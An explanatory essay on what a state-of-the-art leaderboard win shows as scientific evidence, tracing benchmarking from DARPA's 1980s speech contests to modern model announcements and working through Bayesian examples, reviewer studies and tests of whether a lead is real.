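# State-of-the-Art Results as Scientific Evidence: What a Leaderboard Win Shows and What Else to Ask For

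## Benchmarks, leaderboards and why research came to rely on them

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Researchers can't tell how well such a program will perform just by inspecting it, so they test it, usually on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed task with test data and a scoring rule, which anyone can use to compare systems. The system with the best score so far is called the state of the art (SOTA), as is the score itself.

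Researchers disagree about how much a best score proves. Critics say the field treats it as proof of a scientific claim when it may owe more to the winning team's skill, budget or luck. Defenders answer that shared tests are the field's best protection against judging work by who did it. The people who introduced shared tests were trying to stop reputation from deciding how work was judged.

### How a benchmark works

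In an invented example of a benchmark, the task is to turn recorded speech into text. The organisers publish 10,000 recorded sentences with correct transcripts as training data, which teams use to build their systems. They keep back another 500 sentences, 4,000 words in all, as a test set used only for scoring, because a system built from those sentences might do well by memorising the answers. A scoring program lines up each system's output with the correct transcript and counts the words the system got wrong (substitutions), missed (deletions) and added (insertions).

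| System | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | Words correct | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 270 | 130 | 80 | 90.0% | 12.0% |
| System A | 200 | 40 | 100 | 94.0% | 8.5% |
| System B (new) | 190 | 66 | 56 | 93.6% | **7.8%** |

The metric is the rule that turns performance into a number. Here it is the word error rate, which is the total number of substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For System B that is (190 + 66 + 56) / 4,000, or 7.8%. The baseline is an older, simpler system included for comparison. System A was the state of the art before System B. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) shows a typical table of this kind, in which a paper's own winning scores appear in bold. A leaderboard is a similar table made public, ranked by score, with a new row added whenever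 a team submits.

System A is still ahead by the share of words correct, but that measure ignores inserted words, and System A inserts a lot of them. Neither measure is wrong, but somebody has to pick one before declaring a winner. The people who ran the speech tests described below had the same argument. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) reports a simulation by the speech researcher Melvyn Hunt of how the scoring program handled very bad output. The program aligned two strings of words in the way that gave the lowest total penalty, so it counted a deletion and an insertion as one substitution wherever it could. A true deletion rate of 26.9% came out as 0.16%. The share of words correct hardly moved (19.4% against a true 19.0%), and Hunt thought it the more reliable measure. The distortion was tiny for accurate systems.

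### Funding people, and Pierce's complaint

Shared test data are older than the speech contests that made them famous. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace the practice to work on handwriting recognition at Bell Labs around 1960. Until then, each laboratory had tested its own method on its own samples. Two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write the alphabet and the ten digits, stored the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and used them to test other people's methods. A method by Bledsoe and Browning, with a reported accuracy of 78.4%, scored 19.6% on this data. Different handwriting may explain part of the drop, and there was controversy over individual methods. Bledsoe then trained a system on samples from 40 of the writers and tested it on samples from the other ten, probably the first documented split between training and test data. Highleyman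 mailed copies of the cards to anyone who would pay for duplication and shipping, but warned that a proper standard should be "certainly more complete than this data of mine."

Most research on artificial intelligence at the time had nothing of the sort. Its main patron, the US Defense Department's research agency (now DARPA), judged researchers by reputation. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing programme from 1962 to 1964, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" Koch and Peterson describe what followed, drawing on archives and 45 interviews. MIT received $2.2 million in 1963, and for about three decades grants of two to three million dollars a year went to elite groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon with few conditions. Even in the 1980s, some of the agency's managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work they were funding. According to a history that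 DARPA itself commissioned, they went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at project meetings, and by how the other grantees reacted. The grantees kept a code of silence to avoid embarrassing one another.

The best-known attack on this way of working came from John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor. In 1966 he chaired a committee whose politely worded report on machine translation was followed by more than twenty years without American funding for the subject. In 1969 he criticized speech recognition research more bluntly in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, which Liberman (2015) quotes in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*. Pierce thought most people in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers." On how they got their money he wrote: "To sell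 suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

Pierce's insults came with a complaint about method. He wrote that the typical researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or "flops in an obscure way". The work is "an experience, not an experiment", and nobody gains any "simple, clear, sure knowledge" from it.

A draft reply to Pierce, dated November 1969, survives in the files of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who co-organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. The draft opens by saying that it was prompted "more by respect for Pierce's position in the research support establishment" than by his arguments. There was some truth in this. Liberman, who tells the story largely from Pierce's side, remarks that credibility was not a problem for Pierce, and his letter against funding research for its glamour did much of its damage because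 he had signed it. The draft also calls Pierce disingenuous for addressing researchers when his real audience was funders.

The reply concedes that speakers leave out sounds which listeners restore from the sense of the conversation. But it argues that a computer taking spoken commands can also narrow the possibilities to what would make sense at that moment. It cites a system that recognised a 100-word vocabulary in real time with 95% accuracy, and predicts economic uses once machines become ten times faster. It does not answer the charge of deceit because, it says, Pierce gave no argument for it.

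The reply then concedes that results in speech recognition were often obscure, and often through the experimenter's fault. Computer science was a young experimental field and had not worked out what a good experiment was. The reply recommends that researchers plan their experiments so that "more will be learned than just whether the method worked." The remedy the field eventually adopted was benchmarks, and they show very well whether a method worked but not necessarily anything more.

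### The common task method

DARPA made one more attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s and judged it a failure. By Liberman's account, the field received no American research funding from 1975 to 1986. Anyone who wanted to restart funding had to persuade officials who broadly agreed with Pierce.

Accounts differ on who devised the scheme. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, a manager on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, as do Orr and Kang. Koch and Peterson say that another manager, Allen Sears, proposed it in 1985 and that Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. Papers from the time support crediting Sears with the early part. In DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, the organiser names Commander Sears as the manager of the speech programme. A good share of the credit probably belongs to David Pallett of the National Bureau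 of Standards (now NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, who wrote the test procedures. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) traces them back through successive drafts and visits to contractors to a paper Pallett published in 1985.

In the mature form of the common task method, as Liberman describes it, the organisers first work out a detailed definition of the task with the researchers and publish it. NIST, a neutral body, writes and publishes the scoring software. Everyone gets the same training data and some practice test data, while NIST withholds the final test data for periodic public evaluations. This neutral scoring was meant to keep out glamour and deceit. When the results come out, participants must explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another. This requirement, an easily forgotten half of the design, was meant to produce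 Pierce's simple, clear, sure knowledge.

Few people liked regular testing at first. Sceptics who shared Pierce's views said that you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. Researchers said it was like being back in first grade. But the scores let funders track progress, and because scoring was automatic, researchers who had complained about two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Some groups joined even without funding.

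### The contests of 1987 and 1988

In the founding story of benchmarking, as Koch and Peterson tell it, Wayne set two speech recognition systems against each other in 1987. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on rules, and BBN, a contractor in Massachusetts, entered one based on a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as sounds produced by a sequence of unseen states. It estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. Linguists had dismissed these models as "dumb engineering." To general surprise, the statistical system won narrowly. The next year, when five more teams took part, it won by a wide margin.

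The phrase "dumb engineering" comes from an interview with John Makhoul, who helped build the BBN system. He was on the winning side, recalling what the losers used to say. That doesn't make the story false, but documents from the time cast some doubt on it.

Both laboratories worked on the same task, spoken queries to a naval database with a vocabulary of about a thousand words, but in March 1987 they took different tests. Pallett records that BBN reported on 100 sentences from four speakers, and that Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on a different 100 sentences from ten other speakers. BBN's system had also trained on 600 sentences, about half an hour of speech, from each person it was tested with. Carnegie Mellon's test material was for systems that had to recognize unfamiliar speakers. In BBN's final report, *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*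 (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), the error rate for unfamiliar speakers is two to three times the rate for familiar ones.

Pallett also let each laboratory use its own scoring software and gave it considerable freedom in choosing a grammar, meaning the set of word sequences that the system would consider. Some of the grammars had been fitted to a collection of sentences that included the test sentences. Schwartz and colleagues' scores for BBN's system, BYBLOS, show how much the choice of grammar mattered. On the four outside speakers, it got 65% of words right with no grammar, 89.9% with a grammar that allowed about 60 words at each point, and 97.8% with one that allowed about ten. With the 60-word grammar, it got 98.2% when the speakers were BBN's own people. Any of these differences is large enough to account for a slight lead over another laboratory. Neither Pallett nor the BBN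 report gives Carnegie Mellon's scores, so the size of the lead is also uncertain. The workshop's organiser called the whole exercise a dress rehearsal, which seems about right.

The testing then improved quickly. For October 1987, Pallett's laboratory supplied standard scoring software, and the two sets of test material had 100 sentences in common. They also included 40 sentences chosen because BBN's system had done poorly on them in March, which if anything put BBN at a disadvantage. The two kinds of system did not share a single test set until June 1988, when both used the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers and a required common grammar. On the 1988 test data, BBN's word error rate was 3.4% with that grammar and 16.2% with no grammar.

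The June 1988 contest was fair, unlike the one in 1987, but Pallett does not record a rule-based system losing badly in it. The Carnegie Mellon system that Pallett mentions for that year is SPHINX, a newer system that itself used hidden Markov models.

None of this means that the wrong side won. Carnegie Mellon changed its approach within about a year, which is better evidence than a narrow lead in a rehearsal, and the field made the same change. In *Automatic language and information processing*, Sparck Jones (2001) reviewed more than a decade of DARPA evaluations and found that speech research had converged on hidden Markov models and that the competitions had significantly improved performance. She thought the measures might be too narrow, however, since few people want a transcript for its own sake.

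The early contests could not show why one system did better. Saying that statistics beat rules is too simple, because the systems used both. The Carnegie Mellon researchers writing in DARPA's proceedings describe more than 150 hand-built pronunciation rules, but also a matching score that used probabilities. BYBLOS had a hand-made pronouncing dictionary and phonological rules. An experiment inside BBN was more informative. Schwartz and colleagues varied the number of pronunciations that the dictionary allowed for each word and found, to their surprise, that one worked best. Their explanation was that the statistical models already captured the variation the extra entries were supposed to cover. They passed the advice on to Carnegie Mellon, and by their account SPHINX improved dramatically when the team there removed its alternative pronunciations. This evidence is much closer to what Pierce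 was asking for than the order of finish is, because it links one change to the same effect in two systems and offers a reason for it.

The test was also not fully neutral in these years. BBN had drafted the sentences, written the required grammar and distributed its dictionary to the other sites, because its system was the first in the programme to work reasonably well. In the live trial of September 1987, two of the three visitors who spoke to BYBLOS directly were Sears and Pallett, and it misrecognised 4.4% of Sears's words and 5% of Pallett's. This looks like improvisation by a small community rather than misconduct, but the testing was noticeably less independent than later descriptions suggest.

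### From speech to the rest of the field

The use of published datasets and formal metrics spread quickly. Liberman compared the programmes of two language-processing conferences and found that none of the 34 presentations in 1983 used either, while all 274 in 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods. In the early 1990s, Bell Labs researchers released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the best-known datasets in machine learning, and conferences began to run contests without a government agency.

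A Netflix contest brought the public leaderboard to prominence. In 2006 the company offered a million dollars to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. It released 100 million ratings, kept a test set private so that nobody could tailor a model to it, and posted the standings publicly. Orr and Kang report that some 40,000 teams formed and that contestants kept refreshing the page in the last hours. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never put it into service because the gain in accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work.

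The most famous leaderboard win came in the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of well over a million labelled photographs. AlexNet, a neural network, beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units whose connections adjust during training, and researchers widely took the result as a vindication of the approach. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was close to one from 1989. The new part was running it on graphics cards, which made it possible to go from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. They see the rush that followed as the start of a "monoculture".

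Over the same decades, according to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art result came to replace theoretical novelty as the necessary but not sufficient condition for acceptance at the major conferences. In the 1980s, Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as empirical evaluation. Papers then often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see how much data a method needed. Tables of final scores have largely replaced those plots.

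DARPA wanted scores so that, as Orr and Kang describe it, funders could see whether research was on track without relying on the engineers' own accounts. But once a best score helps to decide who gets published, it also becomes a way to earn a reputation, even though scores were meant to let funders judge work without relying on reputation. Orr and Kang quote Pierce's sentence about suckers again when writing about the test results companies now use to publicise their language models, although Pierce had aimed it at people who had no common test to point to.

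## Separating the truth of a claim from the standing of the people who make it

When a team posts the best score on a benchmark, readers tend to think better of both the team's idea and the team. Critics of leaderboards want to separate the validity of a claim, which is how well the evidence supports it, from the credibility of a team, which is how much people trust it regardless of the evidence for that particular claim. They complain that a winning score now adds more to a team's credibility than to the validity of its claims.

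### The argument in steps

A typical machine learning paper offers a new system, an idea that its authors think explains why the system works, and a table in which the system comes first. The argument against reading the table as proof of the idea goes like this:

1. A system can win because the idea is sound. It can also win because the team had more computing power, spent longer on tuning (adjusting the system's settings until the score rose), had some exposure to the test, or got lucky.
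2. The score looks the same whichever of these causes produced it.
3. Readers infer from the score that the idea is right.
4. They also infer that the team is good.
5. The team's new standing makes its later claims easier to believe, including claims that no benchmark has tested.

Statisticians call a result confounded when it has several possible causes and the observation alone doesn't show which ones produced it. BBN's lead in the 1987 speech tests was confounded because it may have come from the statistical models, the grammar or the extra recordings of each speaker. AlexNet's 2012 win was also confounded, because AlexNet combined an old design with far more computing power.

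A team can partly control its luck by trying many times and showing only the best result. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports that before Meta released its Llama 4 model in 2025, it tested numerous private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. The company then submitted a variant tuned for chat that differed substantially from the model it gave the public.

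Inferring a team's skill from its scores is the more reasonable of the two inferences, since winning repeatedly takes skill. But correctly explaining why a system works takes a different skill, so a team's wins are not enough reason to trust its explanations.

Different critics make different parts of this argument. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, describe reviewers who check whether a paper beats the best score instead of assessing it, and reviewers who readily approve work from well-known laboratories. They list these as separate bad habits and don't argue that one contributes to the other. Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, come closer to connecting scores with prestige. They argue that the label "state of the art" carries credibility from a high-status field, which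 makes a method seem more valid and accurate to people outside that field.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 30% of new ideas are sound, meaning they improve a system for the stated reason. An ordinary lab wins 50% of the time with a sound idea and 10% with an unsound one. A rich lab can afford far more computing and tuning, so it wins 90% of the time with a sound idea and 60% with an unsound one. Each lab tries 1,000 ideas, of which 300 are sound.

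| | Ordinary lab | Rich lab |
|---|---|---|
| Wins with sound ideas | 150 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Wins with unsound ideas | 70 of 700 | 420 of 700 |
| All wins | 220 | 690 |
| Chance that an idea is sound, given a win | 150/220 = 68% | 270/690 = 39% |
| Chance that an idea is sound, given a loss | 150/780 = 19% | 30/310 = 10% |

A win should raise a reader's confidence in the idea from 30% to 68% if it comes from the ordinary lab, but only to 39% if it comes from the rich lab, even if the tables in their papers look identical.

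Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. After a win, the odds that the idea is sound equal the odds before it, multiplied by the chance of winning with a sound idea and divided by the chance of winning with an unsound one. The odds start at 3 to 7. The multiplier is 50/10, or 5, for the ordinary lab and 90/60, or 1.5, for the rich lab. The rich lab wins more often whether or not its idea is sound, so its wins are weaker evidence that the idea is sound.

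A rich lab's failure is stronger evidence against an idea than an ordinary lab's, because the rich lab had every advantage. The chance that the idea is sound drops to 10% when the rich lab can't make it win, compared with 19% when an ordinary lab can't. Readers would learn a lot from rich labs' failures, but labs seldom publicize them.

The example also shows how standing can build on itself. A reader who doesn't know about the rich lab's advantages might apply the ordinary lab's multiplier to its win and end up 68% confident when 39% would be right. Impressed, the reader might then give the lab's next idea a 50% chance before seeing any result. Another win, misread in the same way, would raise that to 83%. If the lab's ideas are no better than anyone else's, the right answer is still 39%, so the error has grown from 29 percentage points to 44.

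The rich lab may well hire good people and have better ideas than average. If half its ideas are sound, a win should leave a reader 60% confident that the winning idea is sound. But the reader was already 50% confident before the test, so most of that confidence comes from the lab's reputation, and the score added only ten percentage points.

### How much the argument proves

The strong version of the argument, that wins are no evidence of validity, can't be right in general. It would be true only if a system were just as likely to win with an unsound idea as with a sound one, so that the multiplier was exactly 1, and a bad enough idea will usually lower the score even in a rich lab. The argument can be right about one component of a system. BBN's speech recogniser, for instance, did best with one pronunciation per word, so any good score it got with several was no evidence for the extra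 ones, even if it was evidence for the system as a whole.

The weak version is that wins show less than people think. This is much easier to defend, but it requires evidence that systems fairly often win for reasons other than the proposed idea, and that readers overlook this.

In the example, the first point depends almost entirely on the 60% chance that the rich lab wins with an unsound idea. If that chance were 20%, a win by the rich lab would raise confidence to 66%, nearly as much as a win by the ordinary lab. Someone who rejects the weak version can therefore argue that money and tuning rarely make an unsound idea win. Whether they do is a factual question about particular benchmarks, and arguing about researchers' motives won't settle it.

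The second point is about readers, and critics assert it more often than they test it.

### SOTA-chasing

Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, suggest why authors pursue winning scores and why the scores work. Both are computational linguists, and Church was working at the Chinese technology company Baidu. They use "SOTA-chasing" for papers that report best scores "but contribute little of lasting value to the literature." This makes SOTA-chasing bad by definition. It leaves open how many papers fit the definition, and Church and Kordoni don't count them.

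Church and Kordoni put much of the blame on how conferences find reviewers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It had recently introduced ACL Rolling Review, a system that relied largely on software to match papers to reviewers and required all authors, including students, to review. Church and Kordoni argue that authors could no longer count on a reviewer who knew the subject, so they needed a simple argument that would work on anybody, such as a best score.

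This fits the worked example well. An expert can ask how much computing a team used and whether the comparison was fair, and then discount the win if needed. A reviewer from another area can judge only by the bold number. Church and Kordoni say that authors discovered "empirically" that this works, but they give no data, such as acceptance rates for papers with and without winning scores. Their account rests on long experience of running conferences, which is some evidence for the effect but can't show how large it is.

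Church and Kordoni also complain that focusing on winners draws attention away from what people could learn from a contest. Most people in the field remember that IBM's Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but far fewer remember how. They point to TREC, a long-running series of text search evaluations associated with NIST, as a better model. Participants in TREC sign a form promising not to advertise their results. The organisers of one TREC contest sorted the entries by type of method and found that systems built on large neural language models did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods.

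A finding like that is less vulnerable to confounding than a single team's win because it pools entries from many teams, so one team's luck or skill at tuning matters less. Some confounding remains, since large language models also tend to use more computing power than traditional search methods.

Church and Kordoni also think that people remember a victory and forget the warnings attached to it. In machine translation, the organisers of a 2019 evaluation urged "great caution" about results that put machines level with human translators, and added that the language pairs which had reached parity the year before had not done so again. People remembered the claim of parity anyway. Church, who doesn't speak Chinese, was relying on automatic translation in meetings at Baidu at the time. He found it amazingly good but still far more tiring to use than a human interpreter, who could explain the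 context when something was unclear. Systems have improved greatly since 2022, but that doesn't affect the point about what people remember.

Their proposed cure is in tension with the worry about credibility, because it returns influence to people with standing. They regret that websites and mouse clicks now determine the research agenda, giving a textbook author no more say than a student who is just starting out. They want experienced leaders back in charge and reviewers chosen from among people whose work others cite. They could answer that Charles Wayne, whom they hold up as a model, used his authority to insist on tests that showed funders real progress. That is a fair answer, but it depends on having someone like Wayne in charge, and DARPA's earlier managers had just as much authority and funded people based on reputation.

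### How often papers claim a win

If winning scores are persuasive, we would expect authors to mention them prominently. Oh (2026), in *Position*, counted how many accepted papers at six large conferences used "state of the art" or a variant in their abstracts.

| Conference | Field | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Computer vision | 53% | 41% |
| AAAI | Artificial intelligence | 37% | 36% |
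| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 25% | 28% |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 29% | 24% |
| ICML | Machine learning | 22% | 23% |
| ACL | Natural language processing | 33% | 20% |

Across the six conferences combined, the share fell from 33% to 29%, but the number of such abstracts doubled, from 2,863 to 5,974, because the conferences accepted far more papers.

These figures are lower than one would expect from the complaints. Oh, writing mainly about how solid leaderboard leads are, describes such claims as pervasive, which seems fair for computer vision. But about seven in ten accepted papers don't use the phrase in the abstract, and at ACL, the conference Church and Kordoni were writing about, it's eight in ten. This is hard to reconcile with Koch and Peterson's claim that a best score is necessary for acceptance at the major conferences, unless many authors report their best scores only in the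 body of the paper.

The count is rough. It includes abstracts that mention state-of-the-art systems only to criticise them or build on them, and it misses abstracts with wording such as "achieves the best performance." It also covers only accepted papers, so finding out whether claiming a win helps a paper get in would require the same count for rejected papers.

### What reviewers do with a loss

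Rogers and Augenstein give the best-known description of how reviewers use scores. They argue that conferences give reviewers the impossible task of ranking completely different kinds of papers on a single scale of merit. People who face an impossible question tend to answer an easier one, such as whether a paper beats the state of the art. Reviewers can check that quickly, but the check misses other kinds of improvement, such as a system that needs less data or computing, or one whose workings people can understand. They also list other shortcuts, such as marking papers down for poor English or for studying a language other than English.

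A reviewer who takes this shortcut and rejects a paper because it lost is treating a loss as disproof. That isn't quite the mistake the argument describes, because the same reviewer doesn't necessarily treat a win as proof. The habit is still harmful. In the worked example, half of the ordinary lab's sound ideas lose, so a reviewer who rejects every losing paper rejects 150 sound ideas from the ordinary lab and only 30 from the rich one.

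Rogers and Augenstein argued from experience. In *LAZYREVIEW*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) later examined 684 reviews of 476 papers, written for ACL Rolling Review in 2022. They used the language model GPT-4 to extract passages from the reviewers' lists of weaknesses that might be superficial grounds for dismissing a paper. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience then sorted 500 of these passages into types, and a more senior researcher settled disagreements.

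The most common of the 16 types was a demand for extra experiments without a proper reason, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. "Not SOTA" wasn't in the top three. A language model trained on these labels then sorted another 1,276 passages. "Not SOTA" was more common there, but demands for extra experiments still came first. The model's labels deserve less weight, since its agreement with a human annotator on a sample of 100 passages was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two students agreed with each other about as well, at 0.52, so people also find the categories hard to tell apart.

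On this evidence, reviewers seldom explicitly reject a paper for failing to win. Several things could make the shortcut look rarer than it is. ACL Rolling Review's guidelines already told reviewers not to use it, so some may have worded the complaint differently. A demand for extra experiments can be a demand for comparison with a stronger rival, and "missing the comparison to the latest X" was classified as a separate type. Purkayastha and colleagues also looked only at the weaknesses reviewers listed, so they would have missed reviewers who took a winning score as proof and wrote that under strengths.

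### What researchers say they trust

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, about how they choose language models and what they think of leaderboards. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on computer systems or privacy, and one in another area.

Nobody in this group took a high rank as proof. Seven of the eight knew that companies can train models to do well on fixed tests. One described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space," which is close to how the worked example suggests using it. The paper calls it a paradox that all eight distrusted leaderboards yet kept using them as rough guides. This doesn't seem very paradoxical, because a rough guide can be useful to somebody who knows it's rough. "All eight" also seems overstated, since by the paper's own figures five had known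 little or nothing about such leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow down their choices.

Seven of the eight instead relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and acquaintances, and one put the share of choices made this way at 90%. One of the language researchers ranked peers above independent testers and put the companies that build the models last. If this pattern is common, the argument has the order of events slightly wrong, because personal credibility guides researchers before any score does, and scores matter mainly through what respected colleagues say about them. The interviews can't show where the colleagues got their opinions, and some may have formed them by reading leaderboards.

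Pressure to compare with the best existing system depended on the field. All three language researchers said that reviewers expected this comparison. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems or privacy reported no such pressure, and those in systems or privacy explained that their fields look for things like formal proofs. One participant recalled reviewers asking why a paper hadn't used a larger model, when no university budget would have paid for one. These reviewers recognized that computing power affects results, but they held the lack of it against the paper instead of allowing for its effect on other papers' scores.

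Expecting authors to compare their system with the best one is reasonable, however, and is different from demanding that they beat it. The sample is also tiny. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one university department and participants' contacts, and they say the results don't generalise. The participants were mostly talking about choosing a tool, and people may be harder to impress when they're choosing something they'll have to use than when they're reviewing somebody else's paper.

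### Readers from other fields

Specialists can discount a win because they know how people produce one, but outsiders know less about this. One interviewee had no idea what it meant for a model to score 68% or 72% on a well-known test. Alvero and colleagues focus on one such group of readers, sociologists who want to analyse large collections of text. They found that only ten of 31 leading American sociology departments offered a course on doing this by computer, so most sociologists probably learn the methods from computer scientists.

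They define the "state-of-the-art fallacy" as the belief that whatever computer scientists rank highest will also work best for any question in sociology. They consider it a reasonable mistake for an outsider. They say that they have no particular offenders in mind, and that computer scientists may well commit it more often than sociologists.

To show that the belief can be false, Alvero and colleagues returned to an earlier study of 238,892 admissions essays by 59,723 applicants to the University of California. That study had predicted applicants' scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, from the subjects they wrote about. Using a 2006 technique that sorts words into topics and an ordinary linear formula, it accounted for 48.6% of the variation in scores. Most of the newer methods that Alvero and colleagues tried on the same essays did worse. The lowest result was 5%, from a fashionable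 method that finds topics with a neural network. The best came from keeping the old topics and replacing the linear formula with a more flexible one called XGBoost. This accounted for 49.5%, though its typical error was slightly larger, at 125 SAT points against 124.

Explaining 49.5% of the variation would be the new state of the art on a leaderboard that ranked methods by that measure. A sociologist would gain almost nothing from the extra 0.9 points and would lose a formula that shows plainly how each topic relates to the scores. Alvero and colleagues add that a different random starting point for XGBoost might have changed the order.

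The study uses one collection of essays to predict one outcome, and someone more skilled at tuning the newer methods might have got better results from them. If so, the newer methods would have lost because of who was using them, which is the same confounding in reverse. Nobody can check this on the original data, because the researchers' permission to use the essays ran out and the essays no longer exist. The experiment shows that sociologists would have been wrong to act on the belief in this case, but it doesn't show that they hold it.

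### What companies advertise

Many people now hear about benchmark results from the companies that build the models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers highlighted at least one benchmark result for 112 of these models, so they clearly expect scores to impress people.

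The 11 developers rarely chose the same tests. Of the 231 benchmarks mentioned in their announcements, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers also disagreed about what a test measures. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence." In 36 cases, a developer tested its own model on a benchmark it had helped to create. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks as "narrative devices", picking the ones that suit the story they want to tell about a model.

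Wins are much less informative when a lab can choose its tests. The ordinary lab in the worked example has a 10% chance of winning any one test with an unsound idea. If it enters ten independent tests and announces only its wins, its chance of winning at least one is 65%. With a sound idea, the chance is 99.9%. A reader who sees an announced win should then be only 40% confident that the idea is sound, down from 68%. The lab has spent nothing on extra computing, yet its announcement is about as weak as evidence as the rich lab's. Real tests overlap, so the effect would usually be smaller.

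Baack and colleagues have good evidence about what companies choose to show, but none about how readers interpret it, and a highlighted score isn't necessarily the best one. One of their findings suggests that criticism of a test has little effect on the companies. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported problems with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. For about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions, published research directly contradicted the official answer. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the test came after that report. Since the report appeared around the middle of the year, this doesn't show that interest grew, but developers evidently kept mentioning the test despite the criticism.

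### The missing experiment, and a paper that claimed no win

None of this work directly tests whether people treat wins as proof. A fairly simple test would be to give reviewers two versions of the same paper, one in which the system comes first and one in which it comes a close second. Researchers could ask how likely the reviewers think it is that the paper's explanation is correct, and how far they would trust the authors' next paper. Psychologists did something similar with authors' names in 1982, as Rogers and Augenstein mention. Until somebody does it with scores, the evidence shows only that authors and companies advertise wins and that reviewers in some fields expect comparisons with the best system. The idea that a win makes readers believe the explanation that comes with it is mostly conjecture.

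Reviewers have accepted at least one famous paper that did not claim state-of-the-art results. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. They wrote that they did not claim their images were better than those from existing methods, only that the images were at least competitive. Their method came first on handwritten digits and second on faces in their table of scores, but they warned that the scoring method was unreliable. The case for the paper rested on the idea, and NIPS, the leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, accepted it. It became one of the most influential papers of the decade.

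One paper can show that acceptance in 2014 didn't strictly require a winning claim, but not how much such a claim would have helped. Acceptance at that conference was also partly a matter of chance. In an experiment that year, the organisers had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of these papers, and one committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Rogers and Augenstein mistakenly report the 57% as the rate of disagreement across all the papers that both committees reviewed.

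## Testing whether a leaderboard lead is real and what produced it

A lead can come from luck, unequal effort or exposure to the test, but also from tasks that happen to suit the winner or from a team publishing only its best result. A reader can check for some of these causes using only the published table, but others show up only in the team's own records.

### Chance

A test set is a sample of the questions its organisers could have asked, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. Suppose two systems answer the same n questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the gap between them. Only the questions that exactly one system gets right matter. If these make up a share q of the test, the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is about √(q/n). A common rule of thumb is to take a lead seriously once it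 reaches two standard errors. Setting the gap g equal to 2√(q/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 4q / g²

Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. If exactly one of the two systems is right on 10% of the questions, detecting a two-point lead takes 1,000 questions, a one-point lead 4,000 and a half-point lead 16,000. But on the 1,000-question test, a system that really is two points better will show a lead of two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 2,000 questions.

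In the invented speech test with 4,000 words, System B beat System A by 0.7 points. If one system was right and the other wrong on 8% of the words, the standard error would be 0.45 points. The lead would then be only 1.6 standard errors, which luck could well explain. The real uncertainty would be larger because speech errors come in clusters, as when one noisy recording spoils a whole sentence.

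Details of the scoring can matter as much as the sample. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 papers on how machine learning researchers evaluate their work, includes an example from machine translation. The BLEU score counts word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. Choices that papers often don't report, such as whether to convert the text to lower case first, can change the score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation dataset, first and second place were 0.14 points apart.

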